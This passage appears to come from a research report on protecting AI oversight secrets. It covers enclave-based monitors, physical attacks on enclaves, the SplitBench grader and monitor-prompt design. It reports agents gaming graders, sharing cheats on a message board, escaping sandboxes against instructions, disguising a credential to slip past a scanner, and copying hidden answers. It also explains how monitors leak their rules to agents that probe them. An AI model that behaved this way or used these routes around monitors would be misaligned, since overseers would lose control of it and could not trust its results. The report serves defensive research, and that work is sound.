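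A monitor built on a large model usually needs GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU. The GPU has its own attestation and releases the keys for this connection only after that attestation passes.

Estimates of the performance overhead of confidential computing differ a good deal. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both tested Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company.

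| Measured by | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, generating text | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two open models | 15% and 17% lower throughput; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, tuned software | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30–40% penalty |
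| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training a model | 10–13% penalty |

The table shows throughput losses as percentages of the ordinary speed. Wang and colleagues report them as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower, confidential speed.

Much of the spread comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates about as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode, and that the delay comes from communication. Each instruction the processor sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step of text generation, confidential mode took 2.41 times as long as normal mode, but 1.04 times as long when the software bundled all the instructions into one.

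The 1–3% figure may be too low for a monitor. It comes mostly from tests in which the model wrote long responses, whereas a monitor reads a long record and writes a short decision. Asad and Grunseid attribute the 30–40% penalties partly to workloads that read a lot and write little, because GPUs that share the reading must encrypt the data they send each other. A monitor small enough to run on one GPU avoids that traffic.

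### Monitors and audits inside enclaves

Enclaves are widely used. Phones keep cryptographic keys in them, and Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that virtually every cloud service relies on them. According to *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for private AI services, Google, Anthropic and Apple have each developed enclave-based designs. These designs protect users' data from the companies that process it. Published work on using enclaves to oversee AI, however, consists mostly of prototypes and proposals.

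Jin and colleagues built one of the prototypes, which runs an agent and a guardrail (a program that checks the agent's inputs and outputs) in an Amazon enclave. A user who chats with the agent on Telegram can ask for proof that the guardrail ran. The enclave made responses and checks 25–38% slower, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the agent.

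Jin and colleagues' design would need changing for an agent with a shell, because it puts the agent and the guardrail in the same enclave. They acknowledge that an agent able to run commands there might bypass the guardrail, and suggest letting developers load only prompts, with no executable code. An agent that needs a shell would therefore have to run outside the enclave that holds the oversight secrets.

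*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses an enclave to protect hidden data. A model's developer sends the enclave the encrypted model, and an outside auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single score, with an attestation that ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them.

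The prototype ran a small model, a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens (word fragments) a second, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with a confidential mode to bring the cost down to perhaps five times the ordinary cost. The measurements on the H100 and B200 suggest the cost could be much lower than that.

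*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) goes further and proposes an AI auditor that would run in an enclave, answer questions about private files and sign a transcript of its work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists attested agent actions as an unfilled gap. Such attestation would show that someone with the proper authority had approved each action. Language models are awkward to fit into this scheme because they use a lot of memory and stream their output.

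### What an enclave leaves open

A key store, like a software signing service, signs whatever an authorised caller sends it, so it doesn't stop a compromised program from having false records signed. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* therefore adds five layers of protection around the device.

Running code in an enclave doesn't fix its faults. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The attestation would be just as valid for the 46% it missed, and the researchers warn developers not to advertise attestation as proof of safety. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a measurement means little to someone who doesn't know what the measured code does. The survey suggests that if the code is private, a language model inside an enclave could inspect it and tie its findings to the code's hash.

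Bugs in the monitor program are a more direct danger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a mistake in how an enclave handles incoming data could let an attacker run code inside it. A monitor reads text that the agent wrote, so its operator has good reason to keep the program small and remove every library it doesn't need.

Secrecy and proof also conflict to some extent. Users of Jin and colleagues' system can check the guardrail because its code is public, but a dishonest developer can use the same code to practise getting around it. In the example above, the prompt arrives after the measurement, which keeps it secret but means the measurement doesn't show which prompt the monitor is using. The monitor could include a hash of the prompt in each signed record, much as Schnabl and colleagues include a hash of the test data. An auditor who had seen the prompt could then confirm that it hadn't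 changed.

Finally, encrypted memory doesn't hide what a program's outputs reveal. Schnabl and colleagues release one score for a whole test, which reveals little about any single question. A monitor has to respond to every action, so an agent could gradually work out the rules by submitting many slightly different commands. Terse replies and a limit on attempts slow this down, as terse replies do for a grader, but the monitor's designers have to choose these measures because the hardware doesn't provide them.

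### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on enclaves. All three used a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Physical access to the motherboard |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server |
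| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Physical access and a modified kernel |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, suggests that data-centre maintenance staff or a government might have the necessary access. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that WireTap extracted a key used for attestation. The WireTap researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, then extended the work to newer servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes forging attestations for programs that weren't in an enclave, and passing Nvidia's attestation in the same way. In the monitor example, an impostor could use a forged attestation to get the prompt's key from the key service.

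The manufacturers do not claim that their enclaves protect against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD announced that it planned no fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

The weakness may not be fixable in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues trace it to a simpler form of memory encryption, which Intel adopted so that enclaves could grow from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that an update can't change this encryption. Some operators have responded by checking where a machine is as well as what it runs, releasing secrets only to machines in a trusted data centre, or only to particular processors they know to be there.

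How much these physical attacks matter depends on who the enclave is meant to keep out. An AI company that runs a monitor in a well-guarded data centre is trying to keep secrets from its agent, which can't touch the motherboard. The attacks are a bigger problem for outside audits. If a developer hosts the enclave that holds an auditor's questions, its staff have the physical access needed to read the questions or forge the result.

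### Whether software alone is enough

An agent limited to software can't carry out any of the three attacks by itself. If it had taken over the host, it might be able to run the modified kernel that TEE.fail requires, but someone would still have to install the device.

Other flaws can be exploited without a device. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes a missing check in the firmware of some processors, which could let someone with administrator rights on the host interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a flaw that could let a malicious hypervisor undermine the same protections. Both flaws threaten the integrity of what runs inside the virtual machine. Neither notice describes an attacker reading the memory directly, but an attacker who can tamper with a program may be able to make it reveal the secrets it holds.

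An agent in a sandbox would first have to escape and gain control of the host, and then find an enclave flaw that the operator hadn't fixed. AMD released firmware for the affected server processors in November and December 2025, several months before it published the first flaw. Attestations from these processors include the firmware version, so a key service can refuse to release a secret to a machine that lacks the fix, but only if the operator has updated the service's policy to require the fixed version.

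## The case for needing few secrets: oversight that works when its design is known

Isolation and hardware make secrets harder to reach. An operator can also redesign a control so that less of it has to be secret. If a grader gives correct results even when the agent has read its code, the operator doesn't need to hide that code.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key had to stay secret, and the cipher's users had to be able to change the key at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon put this more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system", and cryptographers now call it Kerckhoffs's principle.

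The reason for the principle is that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. If an enemy learns a key, the army can generate a new one, but if security depends on how a machine works and the enemy captures the machine, the army has to design a different one and distribute it. The principle allows a design to be secret, and governments still classify some of their ciphers, but security shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

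Some oversight secrets are much harder to replace than others. Replacing a signing key takes almost no effort. A list of decoys is also fairly easy to replace, because the operator can tell everyone that decoys exist, keep only their locations secret and move them after a leak. Expected answers take more work, since someone has to write new tests. A monitor prompt is easy to rewrite, but the new version will have to forbid much the same actions, so an agent that has read the old one already knows most of what the new one contains.

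The design of an oversight system is also unlikely to stay secret from an agent. Developers publish benchmarks with their grading code so that others can check the scores. Houlamy and colleagues therefore assume that an agent may know how its work will be graded, either from its training data or from a site it is allowed to visit. Agents may also look for this information themselves. Those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were searching for material related to their tasks. The operator can't easily make a model forget a design it learned in training, and changing the design would make new scores hard to compare with old ones.

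### A lesson from programming contests

Programming contests faced this problem before AI agents existed, because their graders run programs written by contestants, some of whom cheat. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes how the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils, has since 2010 combined each contestant's solution and part of the grader into a single program. The two share memory, so a solution can read the grader's data and change its code.

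To make this hard to exploit, the organisers gave the grader's internal functions names that were difficult to guess, scrambled its input, and had it mark genuine output with a secret string. Some contestants still cheated. Mareš calls such measures security by obscurity and thinks attempts to patch them are futile. He recommends checking the results outside the sandbox after the solution has stopped, with only a narrow, well-defined interface between the contestant's code and the trusted code.

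Coding agents are harder to grade this way than contestants, because an agent may have changed hundreds of files and installed software, while a contestant submits one program.

### How SplitBench grades work it does not trust

SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues released in November 2026, adapts the contest approach to agents. Grading most coding tasks requires running the agent's code, which can then interfere with the tests around it. BenchJack, an automated auditor, had already obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. After a round of patching, it still found working exploits in two of them. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have prevented this kind of cheating, because the cheating relies on access that the benchmark itself gives the agent's code.

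SplitBench therefore separates working on a solution, running it and judging it.

| Part of SplitBench | What it holds | Does SplitBench trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent environment | The task's instructions and a workspace | No |
| Evaluation environment | A copy of the agent's changes, the adapter, and the inputs for one group of tests | No |
| Oracle | The expected answers, unreleased tests and random seed | Yes |

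In the string-slicing task, the agent edits the small scripting language's interpreter, the program that runs code written in that language, so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` produces "ace". The agent can run the interpreter as often as it likes in its own environment, but those runs don't count towards its score.

When the agent stops, SplitBench collects the candidate, which is the set of files the agent changed within folders specified for the task. For this task, the candidate includes the interpreter's source code but not its test files or any compiled files, so a test that the agent had tampered with would not be collected. Any program the agent had left running would also be excluded.

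SplitBench copies the candidate onto a clean copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter there. It then runs each group of tests in a fresh copy of that build and destroys the copy afterwards. These evaluation environments have no network access.

A small program called the adapter runs inside each evaluation environment. It receives a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but not their expected values. It runs the modified interpreter on each expression and reports the result without checking whether it is correct.

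The Oracle, a trusted program that runs outside all these environments, makes that decision by comparing the reported value with the "ace" in its hidden data. The original test kept the expression, the expected value and the comparison in one file, which ran alongside the agent's code. The conversion covers 12 such tests with 109 inputs.

SplitBench assumes that the candidate may take over the entire evaluation environment, including the adapter. A false report that every test passed would achieve nothing, because the Oracle checks values. A forged reply has to contain the right values for inputs that the candidate first sees during grading. If the task is well tested, producing those values means solving it. The candidate can't pass the inputs to the agent, because the agent has already stopped.

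The Oracle also has to withstand replies designed to break it. SplitBench accepts only one structured value of limited size, with every field declared in advance, and a crash or a malformed reply fails the test. One early Oracle reserved memory based on a number in the candidate's reply, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. A reviewer found the flaw, and every Oracle now runs under a memory limit.

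### Random values for each run

Only the hidden data and a random seed have to stay secret in this design. A seed is a number from which a program generates random-looking values. The operator chooses one for each run and never shows it to the agent. If a test uses random inputs, the Oracle derives them from the seed, so an agent that has read all the Oracle's code still can't predict them. Like a cryptographic key, the seed can be replaced easily.

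Hidden data is less like a key because it is harder to keep secret and to change, particularly in a public benchmark. SplitBench keeps "ace" away from the agent's code but can't remove the published tests from a model's training data. It uses the seed only where the original tests already drew random values, so the string-slicing tests still use fixed values.

Someone writing the task from scratch could improve the grader by having it replace "abcdef" with six random lowercase letters, which gives 26⁶, or about 309 million, possible inputs. A candidate that had memorised the answers to 1,000 of them would have about one chance in 309,000 of having the right one. The grader would have to compute each expected value, perhaps with a trusted reference solution, which is easy for slicing text but hard for many larger tasks.

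*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) takes a similar approach. It generates each task from a seed, and a grader outside the sandbox recomputes the expected outputs on hidden data. It also includes shortcuts to see whether agents take them. In one log-analysis task, an agent running OpenAI's o3 copied answers from a precomputed index in a folder that the instructions didn't mention. With the folder removed, the same agent solved the task honestly. Simple changes to the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without reducing the success rate.

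Under the Olympiad's rules, it is cheating to use the grader's feedback to build a solution that would do significantly worse on an equivalent set of tests, such as one generated with a different seed (Łącki, 2022, *ISC procedures and policies*). Contestants may still use the feedback to learn about the hidden tests, for instance while debugging. Operators could apply this rule to agents by grading a submission under two seeds and investigating any large difference.

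### Results on two benchmarks

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did the conversions, with one agent writing each and another looking for faults. The median cost was about $10 a task at public prices. The reviewing agents found faults in 173 of the 180 conversions, and 67 had at least one security problem.

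To check that the converted tasks were still graded fairly, the researchers had two other models attempt them and ran the new and original graders on the same files. The graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. Another 12 arose because agents had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. The last involved a program whose result varied from run to run.

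The agreement figure excludes seven submissions that SplitBench rejected because two conversions wrongly refused a type of file link, which left no grade to compare. It also excludes five tasks whose original tests check things that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing grade without solving the task. It tried each task twice, once with a general description of SplitBench and once with the adapter and the Oracle's code as well. It never had the hidden data. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts.

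| Outcome | Attacker knew the general design | Attacker had also read the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

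Most of the passes came from tests that were too loose to begin with. One task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. An attempt passed by listing every number below ten million.

The table also gives a rough idea of how much keeping the design secret helps. Attackers succeeded in 16% of completed attempts without the grading code and 25% with it. They exploited weak tests in 34 tasks, and in 20 of those, only an attacker that had read the code succeeded. Hiding the code would have prevented some false passes, although the two groups aren't fully comparable because the safeguards stopped 41 attempts in one and 12 in the other. But the tests would still have been weak, and attackers without the code got 14 attempts past them.

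These results don't show how SplitBench would hold up against an agent that attacked its boundaries. The instructions told the attacker not to escape the container or attack the relay, the proxy or the host, partly because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The same model both wrote and attacked the conversions, so it may have missed the same flaws both times.

In the same study, agents wrote 429 attacks during conversion. The original graders accepted 230 of them, which is good evidence that those graders are easy to fool. SplitBench accepted none, but that result was guaranteed because the researchers admitted a conversion only once it rejected all the attacks written for it.

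### What SplitBench cannot judge

The Oracle checks the values a candidate returns but not how it produced them. In the three faked implementations, the candidate returned the answers the tests required without containing the code the task had asked for. One was supposed to add statistics to a software library but instead passed the work to another library that already calculates them. A person or a monitor could notice this in the stored files.

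SplitBench still relies on some test reports. Of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, 87 have regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. Converting each test by hand would have been a lot of work, so SplitBench accepts the results from the original test runner, which a candidate could forge. It still checks the new feature by value, so forging the regression results isn't enough to pass.

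Some tasks don't fit the design. The researchers couldn't convert 22 tasks, 14 of which needed something SplitBench doesn't support, such as a running service or a speed target. An operator can't measure speed reliably in an environment that the candidate controls.

SplitBench also depends on the isolation described earlier, because it runs on Docker containers and an agent that broke out of its container could get past every boundary. Like *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it treats the model as untrusted, but it assumes that the software around the model enforces the limits.

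### How other graders compare

Houlamy and colleagues compare SplitBench with several existing frameworks. SplitBench differs mainly in where the agent's code runs during grading and how much of the returned output the grader trusts.

| Framework | Where it runs the agent's code for grading | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute | Usually the sandbox in which the agent worked | Tests run among the files and processes the agent left |
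| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The agent's own container | The agent may have changed the tools that the tests use |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | A separate environment with the agent's changes applied | Files the agent added are there when the tests run |
| SWE-bench | A fresh container with the agent's changes applied | The grader reads the result from a log that the agent's code can influence |
| Rewardkit Worker | The grader's container, under an account with few permissions | The expected answers are in the same container, behind file permissions |
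| SplitBench | A fresh environment for each group of tests | The Oracle can't see how the candidate computed its answers |

The Rewardkit Worker is the closest alternative to SplitBench. The developers of Harbor, the task format that Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE share, proposed it in October 2026, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. Like SplitBench, it is based on the idea that submitted code shouldn't report its own result. Each task's author decides whether to use it, whereas SplitBench applies its separation to every task. The comparison comes from SplitBench's designers, who chose properties that their system was built to have.

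Moving the tests to another container may not be enough if the result is still decided there. Zeng and colleagues, cited by Houlamy and colleagues, did this with Terminal-Bench tasks and then strengthened the tests over several rounds. The strongest attacker that could read the tests still succeeded in 63% of its attempts. The equivalent figure for SplitBench is 25%, but with different attackers and tasks.

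### Whether to hide a monitor prompt

A monitor prompt is harder than the Oracle to separate into a public design and a small secret. The Oracle's method can be public because the comparison with "ace" is exact. A monitor is a language model that applies written rules to situations their authors didn't foresee, and it makes mistakes. An agent that knows the rules can better guess where those mistakes might be.

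This is the main argument for hiding the prompt, and the SplitBench results support it to some extent. Attackers found more of the weak tests once they could read the code, and those tests were like gaps in a monitor's rules. Hiding a prompt also takes little extra work if the monitor already runs on another machine. Kerckhoffs's principle allows this as long as the monitor would still be useful after a leak.

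Operators often have to assume that the agent knows the rules. Anthropic lets users print its default rules, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a model that reviews the actions of its Codex coding agent, points readers to the model's exact policy in a public code repository. Users need this access because, if a monitor blocks legitimate work, they have to know which rule was responsible and how to write an exception.

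The agent also needs to know some of the rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, its monitor reads the same project instructions as the agent, so one line telling the agent never to overwrite shared history guides both. Hiding that line from the agent would only lead to more blocked actions.

A rule can work even if the agent knows it, as long as the agent can't create the evidence the rule depends on. Anthropic's monitor treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. Knowing this doesn't help the agent much, because it can't write the user's messages. The monitor also judges the real effect of an action, so hiding a dangerous command in a harmless-looking script shouldn't change the decision.

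Public rules still need protection from tampering. Anthropic's monitor ignores its settings if they come from a project's own folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise add exceptions for itself. For actions that must never happen, the documentation recommends fixed prohibitions in centrally managed settings. These apply before the monitor sees the action, and neither the user nor the monitor can override them.

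Secrecy would do little about the errors that Anthropic has described. In most of the missed actions, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. The agents were overeager and weren't trying to exploit the rules. To test the monitor against an agent that had studied its prompt, an operator could give the prompt to a test agent, as the SplitBench researchers did with their grading code.

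Random choices can serve as something like a secret key in a public monitoring scheme. Suppose an operator announces that a second, stricter reviewer will examine a random tenth of all actions. The agent knows the scheme but not which actions the reviewer will see. If the reviewer recognises every violation it examines, an agent that commits 20 violations has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding detection. The operator can draw new random numbers for every run, so there is no lasting secret to leak. But the scheme is much less useful against a single disastrous action, which the second reviewer would miss nine times out of ten.

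### How verdicts reveal the rules

The more detail a monitor's decisions contain, the faster they reveal its hidden rules. A plain yes or no conveys at most one bit of information. A refusal that also names one of twenty rules can convey more than four bits, and a written explanation may reveal much of the rule itself.

Mareš made a similar estimate for contest graders that report the time and memory each test used. He calculated that a submission could leak about 13 bits per test, too little to copy a large test file but enough to reveal its size and other basic features. He advises organisers to publish only summary figures, such as the longest running time and the number of tests passed. SplitBench avoids the problem by sending results only to the operator.

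A monitor that blocks actions has to send the agent some reply, and current products send fairly detailed ones. Anthropic's refusals can include the name of the matching rule, and anyone with the product can look up the rule's full wording. OpenAI's reviewer returns its reasoning to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround.

These explanations help agents that are trying to comply. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. A refusal without an explanation would reveal less about the rules, but the agent would have to guess what was wrong, and it would still learn about the rules from repeated attempts.

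Both companies limit those attempts. Anthropic's product stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in total and asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is present. OpenAI's also interrupts the agent after three in a row, and the company watches for attempts to game the reviewer. These limits restrict how much an agent can learn from refusals in one session, but it can also learn from approvals, which don't count towards the limit.

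An operator can keep some rules hidden by putting them in a separate reviewer that reads the logs and reports only to people. Houlamy and colleagues suggest reviewing the records of graded runs in this way to find faked implementations. They would leave the final decision to a person, since the agent writes part of the record and might mislead an automated reviewer. This reviewer can't block an action in time, but the agent never sees its verdicts and so can't use them to work out the rules.

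## The case for changing behaviour: training, instructions and watching for probing

Isolation, hardware and well-designed graders limit what an agent can gain by looking for secrets, but they don't affect whether it looks. Its behaviour matters because these defences have flaws. A container may be misconfigured, an enclave may run outdated firmware, and a comment in a grading file may reveal the answer. An agent that doesn't look for secrets is unlikely to find these flaws.

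To break through a boundary, an agent has to try and then succeed. Suppose that 1% of an agent's runs include an attempt and 1% of attempts succeed, so one run in 10,000 exposes the secret. Making attempts 100 times rarer would then help as much as making the boundary 100 times harder to break. Rarer attempts would also reduce the risk from flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Boundaries may become easier to break as models improve. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

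### How training can teach an agent to search

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent can earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Training then reinforces whatever the agent did, including its search for a way around the rules.

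OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes two cases from training. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that let it into the environment holding the original, and it copied the code into its submission. The submission received a reward, so training had in effect rewarded the agent for obtaining hidden data.

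In the other case, the agent had to publish a post on a local social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this too. This environment contained no secrets, but an agent that learns to explore the whole machine whenever a tool can't do what it needs may later do the same on a machine that does contain them.

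OpenAI then used models to search the written reasoning from past training runs for what it calls out-of-bounds probing, in which an agent tests its surroundings for access that the task doesn't give it. This probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that drove most of the July attack. Cheating in general also rose, though most of it was finding answers on public websites or in version histories.

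The rise fits the idea that rewards taught the behaviour, but it could also reflect greater skill. An agent that gets better at using a shell will notice more ways around an obstacle, even if it is no more willing to use them. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by retraining the model without the suspect tasks. METR recommends such experiments, as well as searches of the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) did not cover training, so the evidence about training comes from OpenAI alone.

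### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

In July, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unofficial message board where they shared ways to cheat. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

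Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, so either the estimate is too high or some of the recorded solutions used another route. Either way, agents mostly looked for help when honest work was failing.

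Impossible tasks can also arise by accident. In May 2026, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get out through the internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

The more reasoning an agent could do, the more likely it was to join the message board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model built to work for long periods. Earlier models usually returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one test, its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the public project's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness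 in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub, a step earlier models had given up on.

Persistence also makes these agents useful, so developers can't simply train it away. One reader of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a March 2026 post by an OpenAI researcher, suggests a narrower aim. When a barrier looks deliberate, the agent would consider whether there might be a good reason for it and, if it can't think of one, ask the user before working around it.

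### Repairing tasks and rewards

The most direct remedy is to repair impossible tasks or remove them from training. If that isn't practical, a developer could reward an agent for saying it can't complete a task, which gives it an honest way to finish. OpenAI says it now trains models to be more honest about their actions, abilities and failures.

Developers can also withhold the reward from runs that used unintended access. OpenAI is adding reward models that check for unsafe behaviour as well as success, and setting thresholds at which staff must contain a problem, correct it during training or fix it before the next run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

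Withholding rewards for unintended access requires someone to decide which access was unintended. Some shortcuts are good engineering, such as using a library that already does most of the job, and OpenAI concedes that the boundary between these and unintended access is hard to draw in training. If a reviewer catches clumsy probing but misses subtle probing, training discourages only the clumsy kind and may still reward the subtle kind. If detected probing then falls, the agent may have stopped searching or become harder to catch. Developers therefore need some tests and reviewers whose results are not used to set the reward.

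### Pressure and prohibitions

Instructions are much easier to change than training. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how a user's tone and wording affect an agent's cheating when it can read the answers. They built 34 machine-learning tasks from public competitions, covering tables, text and images. Each workspace contained training data and a public test set with its answers, while a second test set stayed hidden. The agent could read and edit files and run the evaluation. After each round, for up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one.

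The researchers ran 13 agents three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. They counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round, for instance by copying them into its predictions or training on them. A model judged the runs and classed 403 as exploitative. Its judgments matched those of most human reviewers on 92% of the rounds they checked, and its errors were mainly missed exploitation.

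Chen and colleagues then varied the pressure from the user. At every level, four agents each attempted three of the tasks once, for a total of 12 runs.

| Pressure | Example of the user's wording | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Relative hidden-test performance (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Please try another clean improvement." | 25% | 19.67 | 0.92 |
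| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 58.3% | 8.17 | 0.44 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 75% | 4.08 | 0.33 |
| Very high | Swearing and insults | 41.7% | 12.17 | 0.31 |

Raising the pressure from low to high made exploitation start more than 15 rounds earlier, and the agents' work did worse on the hidden test. With hostile messages, the shift in timing was partly reversed, but the decline in the work was not. There were so few runs that the partial reversal may be due to chance.

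A second experiment varied the instructions under high pressure. With the standard instructions, all 12 runs were exploitative. A gentle reminder to treat the public answers as part of a held-out test reduced the share to 75%, and an explicit ban on using them for "training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction" reduced it to 8.3% (one run in 12).

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder and decided not to train on the answers, but copied them straight into its submission, which the reminder hadn't explicitly forbidden. It scored 1.00 on the public test and 0.01 on the hidden one. Under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a similar shortcut on another task, then reread its instructions and dropped the idea.

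The drop from 12 runs to one is too large to dismiss as luck, but the remaining rate is very uncertain. Even if the 12 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 38%. The agents also had the answers in plain view and had to leave them alone, so the study provides little evidence about whether a ban stops an agent from searching for answers elsewhere.

OpenAI has a preliminary result closer to that question. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request) from one of its products, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 compared with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to evaluate research models. OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in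 another. The Codex prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. OpenAI also doesn't publish the number of runs.

The ExploitGym agents already had instructions to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail the task. Wijk and colleagues describe how the agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. They soon worked out how to generate the capture flags, but they expected a grader to read their records and reject a flag obtained that way, a check OpenAI had never set up. Many therefore looked for ways to make the cheating appear legitimate.

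The results may differ because the agents in the coding study could always try to build a better model, while an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to make progress. The length of the runs may matter too. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay aligned for longer.

Telling an agent not to open a particular file of decoys reveals that the file exists and where it is. Operators can avoid this with a general rule against looking for grading material, monitoring settings or credentials that the task didn't supply.

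### Probing as a warning sign

If an agent still probes, its operator has a chance to intervene before it finds anything. Aonzo and colleagues recommend watching for behaviour such as repeated checks of system properties, timing or tool responses, and treating it as a sign of risk. They would combine this with least privilege, rate limits and controls on high-impact actions, so that the agent can't do much while somebody investigates.

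Honest work can look like probing. A programmer whose login fails may look for other credentials, as one of Anthropic's agents did. Reviewing a whole session makes the purpose clearer than reviewing one command at a time. In one session at OpenAI, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked it because its code contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential. Individual steps looked acceptable, but nobody would have approved their combined purpose.

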